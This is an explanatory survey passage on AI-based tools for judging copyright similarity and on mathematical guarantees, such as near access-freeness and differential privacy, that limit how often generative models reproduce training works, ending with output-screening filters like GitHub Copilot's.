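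### Ten evaluators for fiction

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* describes PSALM, a system that compares passages of fiction. Its developers based it on EU copyright law but also relied on American cases, including *Nichols*, for plot and stock material. Six of its ten evaluators score similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene sequence and world-building. The other four score parody, pastiche, quotation and the use of stock elements, any of which might make a similarity lawful.

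Each evaluator divides its subject into five or six questions. For plot, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compares the events and their causes, the overall structure, the conflicts, the turning points, the handling of time, and how the threads come together. It answers each question on a five-level scale, from clearly different to near-identical. From these answers and weights that the developers chose, it then picks an overall level, which the program converts to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

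The weights are meant to reflect the law, so a shared chain of specific events counts for more than a shared role such as "mentor", which is close to an unprotected idea. PSALM would presumably give the lighthouse paraphrase a high score for plot, although the paraphrase shares almost no wording with the original sentence.

Some of the design choices fit the law less well:

- **Stock material.** PSALM scores stock elements separately and doesn't remove them before comparing the texts. If a pair scores 0.8 for plot and 0.8 for stock elements, someone still has to work out how much of the shared plot the first author owns.
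- **Writing style.** This evaluator looks at features such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, and its instructions on vocabulary tell the model to ignore meaning. Two authors who independently write short, plain sentences could get a high score. The EU test looks for recognisable creative elements, and sentence length alone would rarely be one.
- **Weighted answers.** A high answer to one question can make up for a low answer to another. The developers acknowledge that legal conditions often don't work this way. In EU law, for example, a quotation needs a legitimate purpose, however carefully it names its source.

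To validate PSALM, the developers wrote 50 pairs of texts, five for each evaluator, each meant to match one level of the scale. They ran every pair five times. About 95% of the scores were within 0.1 of the intended score, and the average error was 0.037. The largest errors were on character and pastiche.

The same people wrote the instructions and the test pairs, so the result shows that GPT-5-nano follows the instructions consistently, but not that a copyright lawyer would accept them. The developers call the result "evidence of measurement stability, not of legal validity". They expect PSALM to be better at detecting very high or very low similarity than at deciding borderline cases, where users most need help.

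An earlier program, AIStorySimilarity, had a more independent test. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* reports that the program's scores for plot and character correlated with people's ratings at 0.72 to 0.85. But those people were rating how alike the stories were, which doesn't settle whether one infringed another.

PSALM can still detect similarities that a text-matching filter misses. Its developers trained a small Llama model on translated Dutch literature from before 1900, then used a technique called unlearning to suppress some of the works. Exact copies of those works disappeared from the outputs, and the average style and content scores fell from nearly 1 to between about 0.2 and 0.35. Some outputs still scored as very similar in character or world-building, and exact matching would have missed them.

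### When the model already knows the verdict

Neither CopyJudge nor PSALM was tested on decided cases. Such a test would be more relevant to the law, but a model may already know how the cases ended. A model given the music of "Taurus" and "Stairway to Heaven" could recognise the songs, remember that Led Zeppelin won, and give convincing reasons without comparing the notes. A high score on famous cases might reflect memory of the outcomes, which would make it a poor guide to how the model would judge the illustrator's fox.

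A researcher could check whether a model is recalling case outcomes from its training data by giving it only the names of the works. If it still predicts the outcomes, comparing the works adds little to its predictions. Changing the names and titles in the works is less reliable, because a model can recognise a famous plot or melody without them. The researcher could also use only cases decided after the model's training data ends. However, few copyright cases reach a decision on similarity each year, and the next model's training data will include them.

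The model's training data can also be out of date. A model trained on the January 2026 opinion in the Miles Davis tattoo case, but not on the June order vacating it, might treat the opinion as settled law.

Famous characters cause a similar problem. GPT-4o can recognise Mickey Mouse in a generated picture without looking closely at the reference image. This may explain much of CopyJudge's lead on cartoon characters, where SSCD, which only compares the two pictures, did little better than chance. Recognition helps a company that wants to keep Mickey Mouse out of its outputs, but not an illustrator whose work the model doesn't know. A fairer test would include pictures by little-known artists. PSALM's validation largely avoided the problem because its developers wrote new texts.

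### Comparing whole bodies of work

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that comparing works in pairs is a poor way to assess a generator, which can produce an almost unlimited number of outputs. They compare a sample of its outputs with a sample of other works and test whether the two samples differ systematically. They convert every work to an embedding and calculate a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

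MMD² = (average similarity within sample X) + (average similarity within sample Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

The similarity of two works here is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their embeddings and σ sets the scale. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each sample and 0.5 between the samples, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.6. If all three averages are 0.8, MMD² is 0.

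To test whether a result could be due to chance, the program mixes the two samples, splits them at random 500 times and recalculates MMD² each time. If almost none of the random splits gives a value as large as the original, the program classifies the samples as coming from different sources.

Mukherjee and Chang first tried their method on handwritten digits, where six pictures of each digit were enough to tell even 4s from 9s almost every time. Distinguishing patent summaries from different technical fields took 7 to 15 summaries per field. The main experiment used 2,500 human artworks in ten styles and 2,500 pictures from each of two image generators. The human and AI pictures differed significantly in all ten styles, although people in an earlier study could tell them apart only about 58% of the time.

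For scale, the researchers also compared human art movements with each other. MMD² was 0.027 between Impressionism and Realism, and 0.859 between Art Nouveau and Japanese ukiyo-e prints. It averaged 0.837 between human art and Stable Diffusion's pictures. They take this as evidence that generators mostly produce new combinations rather than simply repeat their training data.

However, a systematic difference is weak evidence that a generator's pictures are not copies. The researchers added visual noise to human paintings and compared them with the clean versions. The test showed no significant difference with light noise, but it did with heavy noise, even though every noisy picture was a copy of a clean one.

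The test can also miss rare copying. If a fraction ε of a generator's outputs are straight copies from its training data and the rest are new, the MMD² between the outputs and the training data is (1 − ε)² times what it would be without the copies. If one output in a hundred is a copy, a value of 0.837 falls only to about 0.820, though a million outputs would include 10,000 copies.

Mukherjee and Chang recognise this and recommend a separate search for near-copies. Their search flagged seven of the 5,000 AI pictures, and all seven had different subjects from the paintings they matched. But the search covered only 2,500 human works, which stood in for training data the researchers could not see.

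This test can help determine whether one source of works differs, as a whole, from another. That could matter if a plaintiff claimed that a generator only replayed its training data, or in disputes about originality, which the paper also addresses. But an infringement claim is usually about a particular output. The illustrator has one drawing and one picture to compare it with, and the formula needs at least two works in each sample. Even Sobel's painter, with 500 portraits in one book, could not use the test on page 501 alone.

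### How much the source work helps

A third approach uses no AI model at all. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, ask how much easier it is to describe the accused work if the source work is available. They imagine computer programs that print out the accused work. A program's cost is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. If K is the lowest possible cost, x the source work and y the accused work, then:

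derivation similarity = K(y, given the background) − K(y, given the background and x)

The background contains everything that anyone may use, such as facts, ideas and public-domain works, and both programs get it free.

Suppose the accused work is a 2,000-word story, and 500 of its words come from the source work. At about 12 bits a word, a program without the source work needs roughly 24,000 bits to produce the story. A program with the source work needs 18,000 bits for the other 1,500 words, plus a short instruction to copy the 500, so it saves nearly 6,000 bits. Shuffling the copied sentences would defeat a search for long matches, but the program could reorder them with a few extra instructions and still save almost as much. An independent story based on the same idea would save almost nothing, because the idea is already in the background.

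The running-time term discourages brute force. Without a penalty for running time, a short program could try every possible text until it found one that passed some check. The term hardly affects ordinary programs, because doubling the running time adds only one bit.

Finding K exactly would mean searching through an astronomical number of possible programs, which is impractical for any real work. Scheffler and colleagues therefore suggest making the parties compete:

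1. The parties agree on the background.
2. The plaintiff submits the shortest program she can find that produces the accused work using the source work.
3. The defendant submits the shortest program he can find that produces it without the protected parts of the source work.
4. An impartial person runs both programs and subtracts the plaintiff's cost from the defendant's.

Each side has a reason to keep its program short, because a needlessly long one moves the result in the opponent's favour. The defendant can start from how he actually made the work. The parties could use cryptographic proofs to establish the lengths of their programs without publishing them.

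People still have to supply most of the legal judgment:

- They decide which parts of each work copyright protects.
- They decide what else belongs in the background. A defendant could try to hide the accused work there, for example by splitting it into two strings of data that look random until someone combines them.
- They decide how to turn a picture or a jewelled pin into data, and whether the programs must reproduce the accused work exactly.
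- They decide how large a saving is substantial. The framework deliberately sets no cut-off.

The measure also equates importance with length. Eight musical notes, each chosen from twelve pitches and four durations, take about 45 bits to describe, while 20 words of routine prose take over 200. Yet Learned Hand found in 1924 that copying eight notes was infringement. Scheffler and colleagues suggest that a small saving, equivalent to a short phrase, should not count as infringement. That rule could have reversed the result in Hand's case.

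The researchers applied the framework by hand to past cases, including Feist, Kalpakian and Altai, and it agreed with the courts each time. This is limited support for the framework, because the defendant won every case. Once the court's rulings on ideas, facts and merger are included in the free background, almost no protected material is left to produce a saving. In Kalpakian, which concerned jeweled bee pins, the saving was the list of jewels that the two pins had in common, which the researchers assumed was short. A test that included cases plaintiffs won would be more informative, since it could show whether the saving was reliably larger when the defendant lost.

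AI makes it harder to decide what counts as background, the material left out of a program's length. Suppose a defendant's program consists of an image generator and a one-line prompt. If the generator counts as background, the program is very short, but a generator trained on the illustrator's work may already contain the expression in dispute. If the generator doesn't count as background, its billions of parameters make the program enormous, and that length has little to do with what he took from her. The sensible comparison would be with a generator that never trained on her work, but usually no such generator exists.

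### The missing answer key

These tools have advantages over a jury. A program can ignore facts that swayed mock jurors, such as how long a photographer had worked. A lawyer can inspect PSALM's weights and, if they think dialogue deserves more weight, change them and rerun the comparison. A company could also screen thousands of outputs for far less than a lawyer would charge, and send only the doubtful ones to a person.

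Consistency is only useful if the standard is right, though. Three copies of GPT-4o that agree after a debate may share the same mistake, since they learned from the same data.

CopyJudge prompts each model to give a score before a reason. The lists of protected elements come earlier and can influence the score, but the written reason may be a justification for a score the model has already generated. PSALM generates answers to smaller questions before an overall level, which makes its reasoning easier to check.

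Testing a tool's accuracy requires pairs of works with known answers, and every available source of answers has a problem. Jury verdicts are few and unexplained. Published opinions come mostly from disputes that ended before trial. Ratings from ordinary people usually measure overall likeness. PSALM's developers propose asking copyright lawyers, literary scholars and judges to label pairs, which would be a clear improvement on pairs the developers wrote themselves. But experts disagree about the answers in the cases where a tool would be most useful. In the tattoo case, the jury found no infringement and two appeals judges would have found it. A test set that included this case would have to use one of those answers and mark a tool wrong for giving the other.

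A test set could record that disagreement by storing the share of experts who found infringement in each pair. A tool that matched those shares would still be predicting the judgments of experts, while American juries are deliberately drawn from the general public.

Some researchers do not define substantial similarity themselves. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a mathematical paper on copyright protection for generative models, assumes that a function for deciding similarity already exists. It cites Scheffler and colleagues' attempt to formalise substantial similarity but calls a precise definition "perhaps impossible".

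## Mathematical guarantees about what a model will output

A developer can limit how often a model produces substantially similar works without defining substantial similarity. Suppose a model that never trained on the illustrator's fox would almost never produce a picture that a jury would find substantially similar to it. If the developer can prove that the real model, which did train on the drawing, behaves almost the same way, then the real model will rarely produce such a picture either. This holds for any standard the jury uses, as long as the same standard applies to both models. Computer scientists have proved several theorems based on this idea.

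### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, called their version near access-freeness (NAF). They wanted to protect people such as a designer who uses a generated picture and has no easy way to check whether it resembles something in the training data. For each copyrighted work c in that data, they compare the real model with a "safe" model that never had access to c. The real model is k-near access-free if every possible output y, in answer to every prompt x, satisfies:

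p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(y | x)

The left side is the probability that the real model outputs y given x, and safe_c(y | x) is the same probability for the safe model. The number k is measured in bits. At k = 0 the two models behave identically, and each extra bit doubles the maximum ratio of the real model's probability to the safe model's.

Let SubSim(c) be the set of all works substantially similar to c. Adding up the inequality over every output in that set gives a limit on copying:

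p(SubSim(c) | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(SubSim(c) | x)

If k is 10, 2^k is 1,024, so a one-in-a-billion chance under the safe model becomes a chance of at most about one in a million. The table gives the limit for other values of k.

| Chance that the safe model's output is similar to c | Limit at k = 1 | Limit at k = 10 | Limit at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | Two in a trillion | About one in a billion | About one in a million |
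| One in a billion | Two in a billion | About one in a million | About one in a thousand |
| One in a thousand | One in 500 | None | None |

The safe model's starting probability of producing a copy matters as much as k. In *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, a blog post about the paper, Barak (2023) compares a copy from the safe model to something monkeys might type by accident. He adds that such a copy would not infringe, because independent creation is lawful.

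The comparison is fair for long exact matches. When Cooper and colleagues checked a novel that Llama had never trained on, nearly every run of 50 tokens had less than a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of appearing. But SubSim(c) also contains looser likenesses. If a prompt asks for a fox in a raincoat, a model that was never trained on the illustrator's drawing might produce something close to it once in a thousand tries, and at k = 10 the theorem would then set no limit. Barak's point about accidents applies to the safe model's one picture in a thousand. But if the real model draws such pictures 50 times as often, as the theorem would allow, its access to her drawing probably explains most of the difference.

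The limit also offers no protection when the user puts the work into the prompt. A safe model will repeat a poem if someone pastes it in and asks for a copy, so the limit allows the real model to repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues think this is the right result, since people don't blame a word processor for what users paste into it.

### Combining two models

Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would be impossibly expensive. The copy-protection algorithm of Vyas and colleagues, called CP, needs only two models:

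1. Split the training data into two halves, so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. For each possible output, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities.
4. Divide these numbers by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

For any given work, the safe model is the one trained on the half that doesn't contain it. If one model has memorized a picture and the other has never seen it, the picture gets the second model's very low probability. The table shows a simplified case in which the illustrator's fox is in one half and a photograph of a lighthouse is in the other.

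| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the fox | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copy of the lighthouse | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| New pictures, equally likely from both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each model copies half the time, but the combination never copies. The algorithm's value of k depends on how much the two models disagree about a prompt:

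k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical models to 1 for models whose outputs don't overlap. In the table TV is 0.5, so k is at most 1. Even if TV were 0.99, k would be under 7.

For long texts and pictures, it is hard to calculate the smaller probability for every possible output, so the researchers also proposed a filter called CP-k. It rejects an output from a model trained on all the data if that model was more than 2^k times as likely to produce it as either of the half-data models. They tested the filter on a standard collection of small photographs, to which they had added many copies of two extra pictures. A generator trained on everything reproduced both pictures. With k set to 500, none of 2,000 sampled images copied either one, and the filter rejected only about 3.5% of the generator's output.

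The formal limit in that experiment was a factor of about 2^501. Vyas and colleagues argue that even this bound may be meaningful, because they estimate that a safe model would produce any particular image with a probability of about 2^−7680. That reasoning covers only exact reproduction, and a recognisable version of the same picture is far more likely. The filter's success is better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

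"On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models" also applies CP to two small language models. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original, and k averaged about 0.23 bits per token. Over 100 tokens that adds up to 23 bits, which would let the combined model be up to about eight million times as likely as a safe model to produce a given passage. By the paper's rough calculation, a safe model would produce any particular 100-token passage with a probability of about 2^−323, so exact copying would still be practically impossible. But the average is a poor guide, because k is largest when the two models disagree most, which is likely when one has memorized a passage and the other hasn't.

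Duplicates can also defeat this method. If copies of the fox were in both halves, both models might favour it, and even the smaller probability could still be high. Vyas and colleagues would handle a work that occurs in up to m items by splitting the data into m + 1 parts and training a model on each, which could mean 1,001 models for a novel quoted on 1,000 websites. Duplicates are also hard to find. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers found some items repeated over 60,000 times in data whose developers had supposedly removed duplicates. Removing one picture of Super Mario achieves nothing while thousands of others remain.

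NAF also limits only a model's outputs. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a NAF model may contain a full description of its training data. A court that accepted the Munich judges' view of memorized lyrics could find that the model itself infringes, no matter how rarely it reproduces anything.

### Whether the same result would have happened anyway

The name "near access-freeness" suggests a legal argument that the defendant could have got the output without access to the work. Lee and colleagues reply that, under copyright law, a defendant who copied one work can't excuse himself by showing that he would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. They adapt an example from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that someone who had never heard of Keats but composed the "Ode on a Grecian Urn" anew would own the copyright in that poem. They call this second poet "Shmeats" and say that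 nobody who copied Shmeats could defend himself by saying he would have copied Keats instead.

Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, accepts this objection in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*. If an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the defendant had access to that work through the model, and it doesn't matter what a different model would have done. Any protection has to come from making such outputs rare. On this view, a company could use a NAF guarantee to estimate its risk before release, but not as a defence once someone has found an infringing output. Vyas and colleagues had left open whether courts would embrace their approach.

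A comparison with a safe model could still be evidence about copying in fact. If models trained without the illustrator's drawing produced the same fox just as often, a jury would have less reason to think that this fox came from her drawing. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a similar test of whether a work was essential to an output, intended to complement copyright doctrine, not replace it. A model can copy a work that was not essential to its output, as the Shmeats example illustrates.

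### How a NAF model can still copy

Cohen proved that NAF doesn't reliably prevent copying, using two constructions that satisfy its mathematical requirements and reproduce the training data word for word. The legal objection would apply even if NAF did reliably prevent copying.

Theorem 3.4 concerns CP. Cohen imagines a training method that files each work in a look-up table under a description of its ideas. When a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary model. Cohen's example of a matching prompt is a one-sentence summary of the advice in the children's book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The prompt contains none of the book's protected expression.

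CP would then train two such models. The one whose half contains the book returns it with probability 1 and gives everything else probability 0. The other has no entry for that prompt, so it behaves normally and gives the book a tiny probability, say 10^−30. CP takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, which is 10^−30 for the book and 0 for everything else, and divides by the total, which is also 10^−30. The book ends up with a probability of 1, so the same step that removed the fox in the earlier example guarantees a copy here.

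This doesn't contradict the theorem about CP, because k can vary with the prompt. For this prompt k is about 100 bits, and 2^100 times 10^−30 is about 1, so the theorem allows copying with probability 1.

No developer would deliberately train a model like this, and Cohen thinks NAF may still be useful in many natural settings. But real models do something similar when they have memorized a famous work, as when the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. A published attack on an image generator also gave good evidence that the NAF filter may not prevent infringing outputs, although the researchers tested a version that differed from the original.

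Theorem 3.5 shows that a small k for every prompt isn't enough to prevent copying either. In its example, the safe model produces only random bits, so it contains no one's work, and the real model may depart from it by up to k bits per answer. At k = 10, the real model can answer the first prompt with the first ten bits of the training data, the second prompt with the next ten, and so on. Each answer stays within the limit because the safe model has a 1-in-1,024 (2^10) chance of producing any given ten-bit string. At about 12 bits a word, recovering a 100,000-word novel would take around 120,000 prompts.

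A smaller k only slows the leak. At k = 0.1, the model can answer "1" about 53.6% of the time when the hidden bit is 1 and about 46.4% of the time when it is 0. A user learns almost nothing from one answer, but can determine the bit with near certainty by repeating the same prompt a few thousand times.

In ordinary use, people rarely stop at one prompt, and the bits add up across prompts. If someone refines a picture through five prompts at k = 10, the total is 50 bits, a factor of about a quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-billion starting chance no longer gives any protection.

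Cohen calls a training method tainted if one fixed strategy can recover works from any dataset. Given only the ideas of some work in the data, the strategy produces something substantially similar to a work in the data over 99% of the time. The user can't be at fault, because the strategy is the same for every dataset and nobody could know every possible dataset in advance. Both of Cohen's constructions are tainted, yet both satisfy NAF. Cohen argues that any guarantee worth calling copyright protection must rule out tainted models.

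### Blameless users and clean rooms

No guarantee can cover everyone, because a determined person can always copy a work, if necessary by typing it out. Cohen therefore looks for a guarantee for users who don't cause the copying themselves, and borrows the software industry's clean room method to identify them. Altai used a clean room when it had new programmers rewrite its program without seeing Computer Associates' code. Programmers who have never seen the original can't copy it, so any similarity in their work must come from something else.

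Cohen's clean room is imaginary. For each copyrighted work, it contains the same user and the same training method, but someone has removed from the training data the work and everything derived from it. Two probabilities describe the user:

- β is the highest chance that the user would produce something substantially similar to the missing work, or to any other copyrighted work that the data gave no access to.
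- κ is the highest chance that the same user copies any copyrighted work in the real world, with the real model.

A training method provides clean-room protection at levels κ and β if every user who stays within β in the clean room also stays within κ in reality. Unlike NAF, this guarantee concerns the finished work, so it covers everything the user does, including a long series of prompts. It also covers people who know copyrighted works from elsewhere. In Cohen's example, a woman writing a children's book owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham* and remains protected as long as she is careful. Cohen proves that a tainted training method can't provide this protection, under mild assumptions about how many ways there are to express an idea.

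The word "blameless" describes a mathematical condition, not a legal defence. Cohen acknowledges that copyright infringement generally doesn't depend on fault, so an unlucky user who met the condition might still be liable. It is also hard for users to tell whether they meet the condition. A judge found that George Harrison had copied a tune without realising it, and someone like him could have a high β while feeling innocent.

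### Differential privacy and golden data

Cohen shows that one known way of training models provides clean-room protection. Differential privacy was designed to stop a computation from revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. For copyright, the record is a single item of training data. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one item, and for any set S of possible models:

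Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

A smaller ε means one item can change the result less, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148. The inequality applies to the trained model itself, so it also applies to anything a user does with that model, including sending it thousands of prompts.

The guarantee concerns one item at a time, so it fails if the same expression occurs in many items. Cohen therefore requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from each copyrighted work. Such a dataset could contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa* because the painting is out of copyright.

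Suppose a golden dataset gives access to N copyrighted works. For each of them, the chance of copying rises from at most β in the clean room to at most e^ε × β + δ in reality. Adding these up over N works, and allowing another β for copyrighted works that the data gave no access to, produces the limit in Theorem 8.2:

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Cohen illustrates the result with ε = 5 and 200,000 works. Stephen King might accept a one-in-a-billion risk of copying in his next bestseller, while someone writing a wedding toast might accept one in ten. Cohen gives the required β as about 10^−15 and 10^−6 respectively. But with δ set to zero, the theorem's formula gives about 3.4 × 10^−17 and 3.4 × 10^−9, so the printed values are too lenient by factors of about 30 and 300.

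The correction changes the practical conclusion, because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about one in a million or one in a billion. The table applies the formula to both values, again with δ set to zero.

| Copyrighted works (N) | ε | Limit on κ if β is one in a million | Limit on κ if β is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5 | None | 3% |
| 200,000 | 1 | 54% | 0.05% |
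| 20,000 | 5 | None | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 5.4% | 0.005% |

At the paper's own settings, a β of one in a million gives no protection even for the wedding toast. A smaller ε gives much more protection, but differentially private training already tends to need more data to reach the same quality, and stricter privacy increases that need.

The last term, N × δ, doesn't depend on the user. With 200,000 works and a δ of one in a million, it is 20%, and the limit can't go below that however careful the user is. The novelist's one-in-a-billion target would require a δ below 5 × 10^−15.

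Building golden data is another obstacle. Cohen calls it hopeless for the huge datasets used to train a large model from scratch, but feasible, if expensive, for the tens of thousands of items that might go into fine-tuning. A developer could commission new works or require suppliers to document what each item derives from. However, a guarantee for the fine-tuning data doesn't cover works the original model had already memorized. Cohen's definition assumes that a dataset gives no access to works missing from it, so a user who innocently received a passage memorized by the original model could count as blameworthy.

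Users can't check their own β. Cohen strongly believes that people can avoid undue influence from works they know, but admits to having no good argument for this. Cohen suggests dividing liability by a rule that doesn't depend on β, under which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify about how often the work appears, but they would still have to agree on which items derive from it.

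### Copyright and privacy

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) raise an objection to the whole approach that would hold even with perfect training data. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, they argue that NAF and differential privacy both limit how much a work may influence a model, while copyright law permits and even encourages a good deal of influence. Authors are supposed to learn from earlier works, use their ideas and facts, and sometimes copy their expression. When 2 Live Crew copied significant parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use and sent the case back to the lower courts. A rule that discouraged any influence from Orbison's song would also have discouraged the parody.

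They give an example of how far NAF can depart from copyright. A generator that ignored its training data and always drew the same original picture would copy no one's work. It could still fail the NAF definition, because the safe models it has to resemble might rarely draw that picture.

They also consider whether a more permissive safe model would solve the problem. Suppose the safe model for Orbison's song had been trained on it and had learned to produce only lawful parodies. The NAF inequality must hold for every copyrighted work at once, and the safe model for some unrelated novel might never have been trained on the song. If that model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a parody, then at k = 10 the real model's chance would be at most about one in a billion. The real model could make much use of the song only if all the safe models had been trained on it.

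The opposite error is to allow copying that the law forbids, and Elkin-Koren and colleagues illustrate it with Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. She had authorised one illustration based on it, but Andy Warhol made 16 works. A model trained on Warhol's portraits could reproduce her protected expression even if it counted as "safe" because the photograph had been removed from its training data.

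Cohen agrees with both criticisms but thinks they miss the purpose of a guarantee, which is to give conditions that are enough to prevent infringement. Conditions that are too strict rule out some lawful outputs, while conditions that are too lenient allow infringement. Golden data therefore counts derivative works as well as exact copies, so Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's portraits could not all be included.

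That is a good answer if a developer uses the mathematics as a precaution. It doesn't help anyone who wants to use the mathematics as a test, because an output that breaks a NAF limit may be a parody, a public-domain text or a list of facts. The golden-data rule also depends on knowing which works derive from which, and Cohen assumes that this is known. The history of Goldsmith's photograph is well documented, but for the illustrator's fox and a similar fox on a greeting card, someone would have to decide whether one came from the other. A court faces the same question when it considers copying in fact.

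### The set that nobody computes

All these guarantees against copying use SubSim(c), the set of works substantially similar to a work c. Cohen never calculates this set and calls that an advantage, because readers can define similarity by the true legal concept or by the opinion of a typical jury. The theorems hold for any fixed set used as SubSim(c), even one that contains only c.

The guarantees also hold when people disagree. If 70 people in 100 would find a picture too close to the fox, one can count it as 0.7 of a copy, and the same addition gives the same limit on the average number of adverse verdicts. The addition assumes that people judge a picture the same way whichever model produced it, which isn't quite true. Participants rated the same images as more similar when researchers told them about copying, and were more willing to find infringement when they thought AI had made one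 of them. Those effects are small compared with a factor of 1,024, so they would rarely change the conclusion.

The starting probability is a much bigger problem. A developer can't say that the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing something substantially similar to the fox without knowing which pictures a jury would find substantially similar. The developer could generate 1,000 pictures with the safe model and ask people to compare each one with the fox. If they found no match, the developer could conclude, using standard statistics, only that the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. Multiplied by 1,024, that bound exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. Supporting a one-in-a-billion claim this way would take about three billion comparisons.

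A program could make that many comparisons, but then the guarantee would be about similarity as the program measures it. In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues object that outsiders can't audit a claim of NAF or clean-room protection, so a dishonest provider could overstate it. They openly replace SubSim with a distance function and a threshold, and count a reconstruction of a work as successful if its distance from the original is below the threshold.

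Mathematical guarantees about a model can be tested and shown to be false, which is an advantage. Differential privacy, for example, is relevant to access because it limits how well anyone can tell from a model whether it trained on a given work. Suppose a provider claims differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0. Then any detection method that wrongly accuses at most 1% of models that did not train on the work can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of those that did. If a plaintiff's expert produced a method that identified half of them at the same error rate, the provider's claim would be false.

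For similarity, however, the result depends on which distance function the parties choose. Saha and colleagues accept that no single measure can easily summarise protected expression, and recommend choosing one to suit the type of work. The guarantee then misses any similarity that the chosen measure misses.

All of these results are also about frequencies. If a system produces a billion pictures and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being too similar to a protected work, about 1,000 will be too similar. The guarantee would be true, and a company might reasonably rely on it when deciding what insurance to buy. But if the illustrator finds a picture she thinks copies her fox, the one-in-a-million figure can't establish whether it is among the 1,000, and the jury will still have to compare it with her drawing.

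## Screening outputs, and what a screening result can support

A company that runs an image generator and a designer who wants to publish a picture tomorrow can both use software to narrow down what a person needs to look at. A sensible procedure goes in this order:

1. **Choose the works to check against.** A developer can search its own training data. A user usually can't see that data, so he has to rely on web and reverse image searches, and on any work that his prompt mentioned.
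2. **Pick measures for the medium.** Text needs a search for exact runs of words and something that can catch a retelling. Pictures need a copy detector and a character detector, and music needs a fingerprint for the recording and a melody comparison for the song. Each makes its own kind of mistake, so one measure is rarely enough.
3. **Set thresholds on labelled pairs.** People with legal training should label them, and the pairs should include stock phrases, public-domain works and close paraphrases. Product photographs and novels need separate thresholds, because their protection differs in thickness.
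4. **Send doubtful outputs to a reviewer with legal training.** The reviewer needs both works and whatever anyone knows about where the shared parts came from.
5. **Keep records.** These should cover the prompt, the output, the model version, the date of the reference collection, the scores and the reviewer's reasons.

Testing a filter also takes many labelled pairs. If a filter raises no false alarms on 300 lawful pairs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. It helps if reviewers judge the works before they see the score. In experiments by Balganesh and colleagues, people rated pictures as more alike after learning that one was a copy, and a high score might have the same effect.

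Records can help either side. A saved prompt may show that the user never asked for the illustrator's fox, while a note that someone ignored a flag could help her prove wilful infringement. Wilfulness raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

### A million outputs

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, and juries would find 100 of them infringing. A filter catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

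| | Would infringe | Would not infringe |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 95 | 9,999 |
| Filter passes it | 5 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,094 flags, only 95 (0.94%) are correct. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 841 hours, or 21 working weeks. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judge 95% of the flagged outputs correctly, they will block about 90 infringing outputs and 500 non-infringing ones.

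A higher threshold reduces the number of reviews but misses more infringing outputs. Suppose it catches 80% of the infringing outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The company then reviews 1,080 outputs and misses 20 infringing ones. If each review costs $5, the original threshold costs about $45,000 more and stops 15 more infringing outputs. It is worth the extra cost only if each missed output would cost the company more than about $3,000 on average.

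The figure of 100 is a guess about how many outputs juries would find infringing. Hardly any verdicts on AI outputs exist, and people disagree about borderline outputs, so the figure might represent 60 outputs that every jury would find infringing and 80 that half of juries would. If the true figure were 10, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

The calculation also assumes that the reference collection contains every source work. If 40 of the 100 infringing outputs copy works missing from it, the filter can catch only 95% of the other 60, so it stops 57 and misses 43. The company's 95% figure could still be accurate for its tests, since it could test only on works it had.

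### What providers check

GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has an unusually well-documented filter. In an early study, GitHub (2021) reported that an automatic filter had flagged 473 suggestions for overlap with the training code. The study's author then sorted the cases into categories and published the data, partly because others might sort them differently.

Copilot currently compares a suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the customer's settings, it either discards a matching suggestion or shows where the matching code came from and any licence it found. According to GitHub's documentation, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The index doesn't include private repositories or code outside GitHub, and the company refreshes it only every few months. Copilot also doesn't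 check suggestions that appear as the programmer types if the programmer has altered them. A match may be lawful, because many public licences allow copying on conditions.

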